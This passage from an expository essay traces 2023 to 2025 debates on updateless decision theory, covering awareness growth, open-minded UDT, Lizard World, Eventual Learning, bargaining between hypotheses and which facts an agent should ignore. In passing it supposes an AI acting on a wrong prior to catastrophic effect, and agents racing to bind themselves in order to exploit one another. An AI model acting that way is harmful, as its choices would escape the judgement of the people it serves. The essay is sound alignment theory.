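| Bob, or the lion | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Other tenant, or Stonehenge | not considered | 20% | 10% |
| Any tenant, or tails | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Reverse Bayesianism would keep both ratios the same, which leaves no probability for the new possibility. One of the ratios has to change, and you can't determine which from your earlier probabilities, because they were identical in the two cases.

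Mahtani concludes that you had other attitudes all along, including some towards possibilities you had never consciously considered. You would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant if you had just arrived in what looked like communal accommodation, but you would be astonished if Bob and the landlord were close friends whose small flat you knew well. You had these dispositions to be surprised before the new possibility came to mind, so they can guide how you revise your prior.

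This would make the two routes more alike. If Alice would have found a crazy predictor only mildly surprising, then she already had part of the prior she "should" have had, and she could recover it without inventing a wiser past self. But Mahtani doesn't try to extend the account to radically new concepts. Someone who encounters an entirely alien idea of fairness may have had no earlier attitude towards it.

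Later work has not produced an agreed rule. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, examines arguments that all support the usual way of responding to evidence, and finds that they support several different rules for awareness growth, some too weak and others too strong. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani's cases with a two-stage process in which you first revise your picture of what is possible and then extend your probabilities to it. Schipper (2025) considers an agent with some doubt about its own prior. The agent keeps several priors, gives each a level of confidence, and acts on the one it is most confident in. Becoming aware of something can change which one that is, so the agent may drop its old prior altogether. This is closer to what an open-minded agent does, but it requires the agent to have had the alternative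 priors already.

The researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk would prefer general principles that assign a prior to any set of possibilities, such as giving every hypothesis equal weight or giving more weight to simple or natural ones. They accept that such principles are often too demanding to compute. Equal weighting also depends on how Alice divides up the possibilities. With one normal type and one crazy type, *p* is one half and she swerves. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor and gives all eleven kinds equal weight, *p* is 1/11, always daring is worth about −0.91, and she dares. As a more realistic approach, the researchers suggest that she think about how evolution or a similar process would have shaped the agents she might meet.

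### How much does the past self get to know?

Thinking about evolution raises a different problem, because Alice learned about it from the world. The researchers define the prior as the one she should have had *by her current lights*, so it deliberately uses some of her present understanding. It is not supposed to use the fact that this predictor has just dared, but that fact is what made her think of the crazy type. She may find it hard to judge how common such predictors are as if she hadn't just met something that looks like one. If she raises *p* because of what she has seen, she has updated and lost the benefit of being updateless.

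Scientists face a similar problem when they think of a hypothesis only after seeing the data. In an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. After all five tests come back positive, it first occurs to her that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

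Suppose she decides that contamination should have had a prior of 1%, with the rest divided equally between the two kinds of kitchen. Five positive results have a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, in a careless kitchen, and practically zero in a careful one. The probability that the strips are contaminated is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.495 × 0.00032) ≈ 98%.

With a prior of 0.1% she would still reach about 86%, and with 10% she would reach 99.9%. Because she updates, the evidence largely makes up for a poor choice of prior.

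Alice has no such protection. She dares if she settles on 9% and swerves if she settles on 11%, and nothing she observes about this predictor can correct a mistake. A small amount of present knowledge leaking into her reconstructed prior can therefore determine what she does.

Adding hypotheses after seeing the data can cause problems even for agents that update. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that agents of the kind Wenmackers and Romeijn describe may never converge on the truth, even after they start considering the true hypothesis. This can happen when they face an endless supply of false hypotheses tailored to fit past data. Their remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting earlier data, and instead score it as if it had predicted those data exactly as well as the agent itself did.

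Alice could adopt a similar rule and refuse to count the move that gave her the idea. This would block the most obvious leak, but it wouldn't control which ideas occur to her. The Center on Long-Term Risk's researchers note that when Alice saw the predictor dare, she might instead have thought that it had really swerved and her senses had deceived her. She would then have had no reason to give way.

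It may not be possible to separate greater awareness precisely from greater knowledge. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a new possibility can change how an agent understands all the old ones, so there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that awareness growth affects and those it leaves alone. The agent therefore can't just add the new possibility to its old prior and leave the rest unchanged. It has to make a fresh judgement, and it can only use its current understanding to do so.

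A coauthor of the post connected the idea with Meacham's *ur-priors* and suggested reading them as the priors you would or should have had if you had been aware of more possibilities. On this reading, your ur-priors change whenever you become aware of new possibilities, so the standard you use to judge your past commitments changes too.

### New possibilities in mathematics

The post does not resolve the case of *logical* unawareness. It describes a logical counterfactual mugging in which you become aware of a mathematical statement and learn a proof of it at the same moment. An open-minded agent should ask what probability it would have given the statement if it had been aware of the statement from the start. But nobody knows how to assign such probabilities, a problem that also arose in the mugging with a hundred-digit number that might be prime.

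The researchers replied that every theory that needs a prior over mathematics has this difficulty, not just open-mindedness. That is true, but the difficulty still limits what the proposal achieves for bounded agents, because they discover many of the new possibilities by reasoning. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could cleanly separate logical from empirical evidence, and thought that going updateless about empirical evidence alone would leave agents racing to influence one another's reasoning. Another commenter in the Center on Long-Term Risk discussion thought researchers should tackle logical priors first, because too much else depends on them.

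The post also considers agents whose early priors are bad because they followed no sensible principle. The researchers want such an agent to be able to reconsider its commitments when it discovers a better principle for setting priors, including priors over mathematics. They add that there may be no such principles to discover.

### Choosing to close one's mind

An open-minded agent can stop being open-minded by binding itself to its current policy. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think it would want to do this only if at least one of three things were true: staying open-minded would take too much computation, the agent expected it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or others would treat a closed-minded agent differently, perhaps because its policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

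That last reason is likely to matter in a commitment race, but the agents that should distrust it may find it most persuasive. Suppose Alice suspects, before the game, that a predictor might change her mind by making her think of something new, though she can't imagine what. As far as she can tell, she will get 0 for certain if she closes her mind and might get −1 if she keeps it open. She sees no downside to closing her mind, because the downside arises only in a case she hasn't thought of.

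A catch-all would help her here. Let *k* be the probability she gives to meeting a type of opponent she can't foresee, and suppose that always daring would hurt her as much against such an opponent as against a crazy predictor. By the same calculation as before, she should keep an open mind if *k* is above 1/10. But she has to estimate *k* without knowing which types it covers, and her early self is poorly placed to do that.

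Like any agent that reconstructs its prior, an open-minded Alice isn't guaranteed to be dynamically consistent. The researchers describe her attitude as deference. When Alice becomes updateless, she recognises that she isn't fully aware and leaves some decisions to a later self who is aware of more. Her early self can endorse this arrangement in general, but can't check in advance whether she would approve of its results. Demski later defended revisable priors on the different ground that an agent with a fixed prior may never learn.

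## 2024 to 2025: whether a fixed prior prevents learning

Demski's defence of revisable priors came out in August 2024. Six months earlier Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless choice about mathematics, had argued more broadly that an agent can't get all the benefits of both learning and committing early.

### Letting an action depend on a fact

Suppose a quiz host will pay you $10 for correctly saying whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. You would win $5 on average by guessing, and $10 by calculating the digit first. In logical counterfactual mugging, knowing the digit can cost you money if it would make you refuse to pay.

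If you knew you would only ever face these two situations, you could get both benefits by committing, as Soto notes, to use the digit for the quiz host and ignore it everywhere else. But you usually don't know which situations are coming or which facts will matter in them. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't help either. If that decision depends on what you have learned, others can predict how it does and exploit it. Otherwise, you are following a rule you fixed in advance.

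Letting an action depend on a fact is therefore a kind of bet. When Alice considered swerving if she saw the predictor dare, she would gain against crazy predictors and lose against normal ones, so the bet was good only if she thought the chance of a crazy predictor was more than one in ten. Soto claims that no rule can tell every agent, regardless of its beliefs, when to make such bets.

Soto had described agents that hurry to commit because they fear learning too much, and Yudkowsky replied that this wasn't updatelessness. On his account, an updateless agent learns by responding to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Learning therefore can't bring it into conflict with that past self, so it never needs to avoid information unless somebody punishes it merely for knowing something. Yudkowsky expected anyone who punished agents this way to end up worse off.

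Soto agreed, and admitted that the frightened agent was a caricature. But the early self has to choose which facts its later actions will depend on, using beliefs that may be poor. Two updateless agents with different priors may also make conflicting choices. A prior can allow for having left something out, as Soto acknowledged to another commenter, but it has to end somewhere, probably well before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

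Yudkowsky's reply seems right for an agent with a good prior. But a bounded agent that responds as its past self would have wanted may ignore something important because the past self didn't see why it mattered.

Soto also wondered which kind of agent would last longer. Suppose a gambler can stake any part of their money, at even odds, on a coin that favours them 60% of the time. Staking everything each round gives the highest average wealth, about six times the original sum after ten rounds, but also a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. An agent that always dares makes a similar gamble on its prior, whereas an agent that updates can at least avoid the crash. But others may exploit the agent that updates until it has little left. Soto didn't know which effect would be larger.

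### The same coin every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* opens with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin lands tails, and you pay Omega $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using the first toss and intends to ask again every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what you do after tails and given you $10,000 for every week in which the simulated you paid.

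The reasoning that supports one payment supports all of them. Over fifty years, or 2,600 weeks, if you always pay, you lose $260,000 after tails and gain $26 million after heads, for an average gain of $12.87 million. (Demski assumes that you can afford this, and that you discount later money enough for the total to stay finite even if the payments never end.) But by the hundredth week, you may feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. Demski suggests that anyone still happy to pay should imagine the same arrangement with a digit of pi instead of a coin.

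The example is a weak argument about learning because you know from the start how the coin landed and find out nothing relevant between the first week and the hundredth. One reader said the case is much like a single request for a recurring payment, and Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with paying every time. Demski came to agree that the example communicates the intuition only to people who already have it.

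### Lizard World

Demski's better argument starts from how we apply UDT. We normally assume that the agent's prior matches the problem as stated, with a fair coin, a reliable Omega and nothing else. A real agent would have to learn that it was in such a situation. So when people say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, they are assuming that the agent has good evidence about Omega and that nothing else in its prior outweighs the gain from paying.

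Suppose an agent's prior gives equal chances to being born on Earth and being born in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is the one an updating agent would follow. (Their own offer is itself a counterfactual mugging, so they leave it out of the test.) The agent is born on Earth and meets Omega. If it gave Lizard World a probability of ℓ and the lizards' reward is worth *R* dollars, refusing Omega is the better policy whenever

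ℓ × *R* > (1 − ℓ) × $4,950.

If ℓ is one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough to make the agent refuse to pay on Earth to please lizards it knows it will never meet. If ℓ is one in a million, the reward would have to be about $4.95 billion. No-mega, in the box with the unknown occupant, had a similar effect. Lizard World shows that the effect lasts, because ℓ stays the same however many years the agent spends on Earth.

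A narrow prior with no lizards in it would avoid the problem, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn. A common choice is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Such a prior includes many strange worlds, and an updateless agent keeps taking all of them into account.

Wei Dai objected that updating agents have the same trouble. One of them might believe that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples. A reasonable prior would presumably give little weight to gods like that, and the same remedy should work for lizards. Demski answered that an updateless agent has both problems, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. The agent may be living in a world with such a god, but it has already ruled out the world with the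 lizards, so an updating agent would no longer care about them.

Another reader thought the strange worlds might cancel out, since each world that rewards updating may be matched by one that punishes it. Demski conceded having overstated the case but doubted that everything would cancel. If a broad prior wasn't designed with this danger in mind, in many situations the agent's choice will probably depend more on worlds it has ruled out than on what it knows about its own. This claim is weaker than the essay's, but it still undermines the assumption that an updateless agent will behave as expected once it has learned what problem it faces.

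### Two ways to require learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might have to meet. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let P_n be that prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to time *n*.

- *Learning-UDT*: for every *n*, there is some time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to P_n.
- *Eventual Learning*: at each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where *f*(*t*) never decreases and grows without bound.

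Learning-UDT is very demanding because it applies to every *n* at once, including zero. After some early period, the agent's original prior and every updated version of it must lead to the same choices. They don't in Lizard World, where an agent using P₀ would refuse Omega forever, but an agent that has updated on being on Earth would want, before each new coin toss, to be a payer. Learning-UDT therefore keeps a fixed prior but restricts which priors an agent may start with.

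Eventual Learning lets the agent start with any prior but requires it to update that prior eventually. The function *f* sets the date of the prior, just as it set the date of the beliefs used to choose the policy in policy selection. Suppose *t* counts weeks and the agent's prior always lags a hundred weeks behind, so that *f*(*t*) = *t* − 100 once *t* is over 100, and zero before that. In the mugging that reuses one coin, the agent pays for a hundred weeks, then stops in week 101, when its prior includes the toss. If Omega tosses a fresh coin every week, however, the latest toss is always too recent for the prior to include, so the agent keeps paying. Demski wants an agent to learn to accept muggings in general without paying forever because of one old coin.

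The definition doesn't require a lag of a hundred weeks, or any lag at all. If *f*(*t*) equals *t*, the agent simply updates. For the version with a digit of pi, one reader suggested a less arbitrary date to stop, the day you would have worked out the digit yourself if Omega had never mentioned it.

The first dice game shows where Eventual Learning stands between the two routes. The hurried agent hears the rules on day 1, thinks the chance of a seven is 1/11, and doesn't suspect a mistake until it recounts on day 10. On day 12 Omega announces a total of nine, and it asks for $100 on that day and every day afterwards. (Had the total been seven, it would have given the agent $800 for each day on which the agent would have paid.) If the agent's prior lags five days behind, it responds as follows:

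| Day | Prior in use | What the prior includes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 | P₇ to P₉ | The hurried count | Refuses |
| 15 and 16 | P₁₀ and P₁₁ | The recount, but not the total | Pays |
| 17 onwards | P₁₂ onwards | The recount and the total | Refuses |

An agent on the fixed-prior route would refuse every time because of its old mistake, and an agent on the reconstruction route would pay every time. Eventual Learning uses beliefs that the agent actually held, as the fixed-prior route does, but it eventually drops each mistake. It can separate the mistake from the facts that the agent should ignore only by date. If the agent had recounted only after hearing the total, it would never have paid.

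Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, and that people who credit UDT with solving decision problems have been assuming that it learns. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. The condition also has an obvious drawback, because an agent whose prior keeps changing is not dynamically consistent. An imaginary critic in the essay points out that such an agent will want to turn itself into an updateless one. Demski replied that nobody had yet proved that an updateless agent would keep itself unchanged either, although Demski and colleagues sketched results of that kind the following year.

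An agent could keep its original prior and still learn if the prior limited how far one branch's rewards could depend on behaviour in another. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* compares this to a common assumption in learning theory, that the world contains no *traps*, meaning mistakes that nobody can undo. The real world does contain traps, but without the assumption it is hard to prove that exploring is ever safe. The critic objects that if reality doesn't limit the links between branches, a prior that does is a delusion. Demski grants for the sake of argument that reality allows Lizard World, but suspects that a bounded agent can believe in only finitely many such links at a time, so its prior might have the limit without having it imposed. That is doubtful in the weekly mugging, because Omega's one short rule covers every week.

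In 2024, it was still an open question whether some rich prior would let an ordinary updateless agent both meet the Learning-UDT condition and learn to act well in a broad class of problems that includes muggings. Demski thought Diffractor had made at least some progress on this question.

### Bargaining between branches

Garrabrant and Diffractor had both suggested another way to limit how much one branch gives up for another. You divide the prior into hypotheses and imagine them negotiating over the agent's policy, each on behalf of the world it describes. The negotiation determines each hypothesis's weight, so even the two sides of a fair coin might not count equally.

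Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit this picture well. The tails branch only loses by paying, and the heads branch can offer it nothing in return, so they have no reason to make a deal. Demski therefore supposes that the mugging is part of a larger bargain. In Demski's example, you have $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times, always about the same coin. The two branches settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their final wealth, which is the Nash solution if each would have $0 without an agreement.

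| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest at two payments. A third payment would multiply wealth after heads by about 1.49 and wealth after tails by about 0.67, and 1.49 × 0.67 is slightly less than 1. An ordinary updateless agent that counts every dollar equally would pay all five times, because each payment adds $4,950 to its average wealth.

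Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy, and it is a toy model, partly because its result depends heavily on the assumed fallback of $0. Without an agreement, the tails branch would actually keep its $500. Compared with that, any payment is a loss, so the tails branch would agree to none.

The result also has little to do with bargaining itself. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of its factors' logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent with a 50–50 prior would make the same two payments if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. The example would then show only that losing $100 reduces utility more when the agent has less money.

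Nor does the agent stop because it has learned anything. If you start with *W* dollars, can pay in fractions and get as many requests as you like, the product is

(*W* + 10,000*k*) × (*W* − 100*k*)

after *k* payments, and it peaks at *k* = *W*/202, when you have given away about half of what you had. Someone with $5,000 would therefore pay all five times. A commenter asked whether repeating the mugging added anything that a single mugging with higher stakes wouldn't, and in this calculation it doesn't.

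The idea is more attractive as a possible way to deal with the lizards. A fair negotiation might allow very little to a world that demands obedience from every other world and offers little in return. Demski would like to justify ignoring such "greedy" worlds in this way, but nobody had worked out how. The answer would presumably depend on how you divided the prior into hypotheses, since splitting one hypothesis into two may double its influence in the negotiation.

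### Being unsure which prior to endorse

Demski's critic makes the more basic objection that a rule forcing the agent to learn would make it ignore good reasons, since UDT departs from what looks best in the agent's present situation only when something elsewhere matters more. Demski answers that reasons based on the prior are good only if the prior is good. We can stipulate that a coin in a puzzle is fair, but nobody stipulates that an agent's prior beliefs about the world are good.

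The critic says that an agent must trust its own prior. A result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein seems to support this: if an agent rates possible sets of beliefs by the decisions they would lead to, it will tend to rate its own highest. But Demski points out that the agent can do this only for beliefs it can write down in full. You can think that a better-informed friend's beliefs are more accurate than yours, or that your own will be more accurate next year, without knowing what they are. The critic suggests treating those better beliefs as one more observation to plan for. That would require the agent's present beliefs to cover every form the better ones might take, and the better ones may be at least as large.

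Demski then imagines that we have discovered exactly what humans value and can build an AI that uses UDT to pursue it. We still have to give it a prior. A very broad prior would lead it to make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, so we would rather give it our own, but we don't know exactly what ours is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI is capable enough to find out which is right. If it remained updateless about this question and gave both candidates equal weight forever, the wrong one might lead it to do something we would consider catastrophic. We would want it to find out which prior was ours and use it.

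According to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, we too are still working out which prior we endorse, so we should revise our prior as we make progress. This gives the open-minded approach of 2023 a purpose beyond coping with possibilities that nobody had thought of. Revising the prior this way is also a clear case of the reconstruction route, because the standard is the prior we should have had rather than the one we started with.

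Cousin_it doubted that the AI would have to depart from UDT. Suppose one envelope holds $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless agent with enough time will plan to do the calculation and open the right envelope. Without enough time, it will open neither. The agent can use what it learns without revising its prior.

Demski agreed that this works as long as each hypothesis concerns only its own world. It can fail with hypotheses that also concern other worlds, which Demski calls *nosy neighbours*. For example, an agent is unsure whether rainbows or puppies are valuable, gives each a probability of one half, and will find out before it acts. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are, because puppies are harder to make. The last column of the table shows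 what happens if the right answer applies to both possible worlds, including the one that turns out not to exist.

| Policy | Each answer applies to its own world | Each answer applies to both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever it finds to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the agent discovers. Under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows in the puppy world count too, and they take fewer resources to make. So the agent makes rainbows even after finding out that only puppies matter.

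Cousin_it couldn't see what it would mean to value something in a world where it isn't valuable. Demski replied that values can extend to mathematical facts, and that some mathematical facts describe what happens in other possible worlds. In any case, a broad prior contains plenty of nonsense, which may be hard to remove without learning. The example shows that UDT can fail to use information about its own goals. How often it would fail depends on how much weight such hypotheses get, which no one has estimated.

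Wei Dai agreed that working out the right prior was a real problem, but thought it was more a question for philosophy than for learning. On that view, the difficulty isn't a flaw in UDT, and we should find a good prior before using the theory. That is reasonable advice for someone who can wait, but an agent that has to act in the meantime still needs some way to choose.

Soto went further, objecting that a change in which prior an agent endorses is also an update that somebody could punish. For instance, Omega might reward only agents that would stick to their first prior whatever they later thought of it. What an agent endorses is a fact about the world, with no clear boundary separating it from other facts, so there is no general reason to think it is safe to act on.

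Demski was willing to assume that nobody would set such a trap, provided the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly if somebody did. Demski also thought an agent could get some of both benefits by paying Omega a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time. Soto answered that with five cakes you can eat some and keep the rest, but you can't both eat and keep any one cake. The two positions are compatible, as Demski noted. Soto is right that no revision is safe against every possible opponent, but never revising isn't either, as Lizard World shows. They still disagreed about what to work on. Soto wanted to study the priors and environment we actually have, and Demski hoped for principles that would help in designing agents.

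### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's argument suggested that an agent should update on everything it works out by reasoning, but be updateless about everything it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races would end sensibly, and it could still cooperate in the more realistic problems that involve prediction. It would do badly in logical counterfactual mugging, but the commenter expected few such cases. An agent that did expect one could bind itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent.

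This line, which the dice game suggested, gives the reconstruction route a definite rule. The commenter found the consequences of ignoring logic horrifying and was willing to lose some money to follow that rule.

Soto doubted that the line was sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that we can't cleanly separate truths that depend only on meanings from truths that depend on how the world is. The commenter answered that a designed agent has a definite input channel, so whatever comes through it is an observation and whatever the agent does internally is a calculation. That makes the line clear but rather arbitrary, because the same digit counts as an observation if the agent reads it off a calculator and as a calculation if the agent works it out internally.

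It also brings back a reason not to think. If Omega tells the agent that the digit is even, the agent ignores this as a mere observation and pays, but it refuses to pay if it has calculated the digit itself. An agent that expects to meet Omega would therefore rather not do the calculation.

Soto also worried about how other agents would behave. If all agents declined to exploit one another's reasoning, each could safely update on its own reasoning. But some might start from different beliefs and commit themselves before thinking much, and an agent that updates on its calculations will give in as soon as it works out what they have done. Binding itself in advance would only partly help, because it would have to choose that commitment early too. Soto's examples mostly showed that ignoring logic leads to disaster, so the commenter asked for a realistic negotiation in which it would help. Soto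 did not give one in that exchange.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning, holds a similar position for a different reason. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Kosoy agrees that nobody can learn while remaining perfectly updateless, and recommends being "priorist" about physics while learning about logic from experience. The argument again involves traps, because an agent that wants to avoid irreversible mistakes in the physical world can't learn about them by making them and has to rely on its prior. Given enough computing power, it can learn about mathematics without taking risks, because it can try another line of reasoning if one leads nowhere.

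This is a better basis for the distinction than Quine's critics and defenders are likely to provide, because it appeals to what an agent can safely practise. But Kosoy's argument elsewhere requires that calculations have no side effects, and they do when someone is predicting them. If another driver can foresee that you will work out their commitment and swerve, your reasoning has already lost you the game, and you can't take it back. Kosoy expected a formal version of the position to imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

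### How far back a commitment should reach

Cole Wyeth, who describes himself as a bit of an outsider to the theory, criticizes updateless choice in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He accepts that consistency is a good standard for beliefs, and that people with different but reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. But an updateless agent loses this protection, and if its prior is bad enough, it may never act on the evidence that the prior was wrong.

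The damage depends on how early the prior is. In the strongest form of the theory, an agent keeps every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible time, even before it existed, in case somebody examined its code before deciding whether to create it. The robot that plants flowers is in that position. But a self from before the agent's creation would know nothing about the universe except what it could work out by pure reason, and Wyeth doubts that such a self would be safe to obey unless its prior amounted to near-perfect knowledge.

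A defender might say that the best agent is the one that does best across every universe mathematics allows, so an agent's ignorance of ours doesn't matter. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that those other universes exist. Even if they do, agents that care only about our universe should outcompete other agents here.

It makes more sense to start from the time when the agent first knew the basic facts about its world. Wyeth argues that a bounded agent can't make all its commitments then, because it can't think through every useful one as soon as it comes into existence. It has to work some of them out later and honour them as if it had made them at the start. This is the motive for the reconstruction route, which doesn't require the agent to give up anything it has since learned about how to reason.

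UDT as Wei Dai introduced it goes further and has the agent defer to its earlier self's beliefs about mathematics too. Wyeth can see that this is elegant but "just would not build a robot that way," because an agent that was once wrong about mathematics might then follow a foolish strategy forever.

This objection is strong against the fixed-prior route but weaker against reconstruction, which would correct the error. Wyeth also says that a carefully built prior might solve the problem by making almost every commitment look bad until the agent was capable enough to judge it. Finding such a prior would be much like finding the modest early beliefs that Demski wanted for policy selection.

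Wyeth's alternative gives up on retroactive commitments. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for the future, and binds itself to that policy. LessWrong users call the result "Son of EDT" because it is the successor an EDT agent would build. It does well in any problem it anticipated, so it pays in counterfactual mugging if it expected the game, but not if it first learns of the game after the coin lands tails. Wyeth thinks success in anticipated problems is all we can reasonably ask for.

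An agent that commits using its present knowledge doesn't have to decide what an ignorant self should have believed. It could still pay forever, because if it had foreseen the weekly mugging before the toss, it would have bound itself to pay every week. The outcome also depends on when the agent commits. If it can modify itself freely from the moment of its creation, it may commit while it knows almost nothing, and its first commitments will be as crude as any early prior.

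Wyeth hopes that the agent will mature before it decides to modify itself, in which case its changes may be sensible. The agent may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that self-modification is worthwhile, and it can use whatever mathematics it knows at each modification. This is plausible for an agent on its own, but in a commitment race an agent needs very little mathematics to see the advantage of binding itself first.

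## 2025: which facts to ignore, and whether an agent would keep its method

Whichever way an agent commits itself, it has to decide which of the facts it has learned should affect its actions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which the answer depends on how the predictor imagines the case that didn't happen. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent would choose to remain updateless, but the proofs don't yet cover agents with logical uncertainty.

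### Mugging with evidence

In this version, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100 to anyone who would have paid on heads. The coin may be biased, and you start out thinking every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the flip that counts, Omega tosses the coin several times so you can estimate the bias.

If the probability of heads is *h*, being a payer is worth

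(1 − *h*) × $100 − *h* × $10 = $100 − $110*h*,

so you do better to refuse if *h* is above 10/11. Given your prior, the probability of heads after *k* heads in *n* flips is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight heads and one tail, paying is worth $10. Nine heads in nine flips give exactly 10/11, which leaves you indifferent. After ten heads in ten flips, paying is worth about −83 cents.

Whether you should act on this estimate depends on how Omega works out, when the final flip lands tails, what you would have done on heads. If Omega supposes that you saw the same demonstration flips, what you do after ten heads affects only what you can win after ten heads, so you should use the evidence and refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the demonstration flips you could have seen, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. Refusing after ten heads would then reduce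 your chance of the prize whatever the demonstration flips were, so you should treat the coin as fair, which it is on average, and pay every time.

Wrongly refusing to pay after ten heads costs much more than wrongly paying. With ten demonstration flips, someone who always pays can expect $45 from either kind of Omega. If Omega holds the flips fixed, refusing after ten heads raises that by only about 8 cents, because ten heads come up one time in eleven. If Omega averages, refusing after ten heads lowers it by $7.50, because a sixth of the cases in which you could be asked for money begin with ten heads.

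An older example replaces the demonstration flips with a single bit. A first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. If the second bit is 1, Omega gives you $2, provided you would have paid $1 had it been 0. You may look at the first bit before you decide. The value of doing so depends on whether Omega, when it imagines the second bit as 0, leaves the first bit as it was or sets it to 0 as well:

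| Policy | Omega keeps the first bit | Omega sets the first bit to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If Omega keeps the first bit, you should look at it and pay only if it is 1, because the second bit will then probably be 1 too. If Omega changes the first bit, the same policy loses money, because Omega only asks what you would do after a 0.

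Both examples support the rule that an agent should ignore only what the predictor lets vary. If Omega holds a fact *x* fixed, the value of a plan is an average of separate values, one for each possible *x*. Choosing the best policy for each *x* is therefore at least as good as choosing one policy for all of them:

Σ over *x* of *p*(*x*) × max over π of *V*(*x*, π) ≥ max over π of Σ over *x* of *p*(*x*) × *V*(*x*, π),

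where *V*(*x*, π) is the value of policy π when the fact is *x*. So the agent loses nothing by learning *x* before it chooses a policy.

"Ignore" is slightly too strong for the other facts. In the table's last column, an agent that disregards the first bit gets 50 cents, but one that pays only after a 0 gets 62.5 cents. The agent may use a fact that Omega changes, as long as it decides how to use the fact before learning it.

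This rule helps an agent on the reconstruction route decide what its less informed self should know. In the dice game, Omega imagines a different total but keeps the rules of arithmetic the same, so the agent should use its recount and ignore the nine. In logical counterfactual mugging, Omega imagines a different digit, so the agent should ignore the digit, even though it is also a matter of arithmetic.

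### Finding out what the predictor changes

A bounded agent may not know how its predictor works. Suppose you have planned for ten demonstration flips but can't tell which kind of Omega you will meet. By the figures above, refusing after ten heads gains about 8 cents on average if Omega holds the flips fixed and loses $7.50 if it averages over them. Refusing is the better plan only if you are more than 99% sure that Omega holds the flips fixed.

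Even knowing that Omega averages may not be enough, because you also need to know its weights. So far, Omega has weighted each set of flips by how often it comes before a final heads. It could instead weight each set by how often it occurs overall. If Omega asks for $10, you should still always pay. But if it asks for $60, paying is worthwhile under this second weighting only when *h* is below 5/6, so the evidence matters again.

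For mathematical facts, there may be no clear answer to what the predictor changes. In Demski's mugging with a hundred-digit number, the right choice seemed to change with every fact the agent learned. If Omega supposes that this number is prime, the number is still odd and still not divisible by 3 or 5, so the agent can use those facts, and it pays. But a full primality test consists of many smaller calculations, and Omega has to change some of them. As with the falsified digits of pi, which ones it changes may depend on the details of Omega's method.

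A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) suggested that an agent could find the dangerous facts by noticing when it expects information to hurt it. An agent that updates would expect $45 if it had to answer before the final flip and nothing if it could see the flip first. It can infer from this that it would misuse the result, and bind itself in advance. Soto replied that only a completely updateless agent is safe from all such harm, which brings back the danger of a bad prior.

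Soto accepted that agents might notice that discoveries in some areas are usually safe. According to the same post, Diffractor had unpublished results showing that good updateless policies are fairly easy to compute in worlds with few "information traps", meaning facts that leave an agent worse off for learning them. It may be reasonable to assume that traps are rare for an agent that seldom meets predictors, but a commitment race could contain many.

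### When UDT acts as if it had updated

An updateless agent with a good prior doesn't need a separate rule about what to ignore, because its usual calculation gives the right answer in both versions of mugging with evidence. Demski and colleagues explain this by splitting expected utility into branches, one for each possible observation, much as in the earlier account of why updateless and updating agents usually agree. If supposing a particular response to an observation *o*₁ barely changes the probabilities of the branches, or the expected utility in any other branch, the agent chooses as it would after updating on *o*₁.

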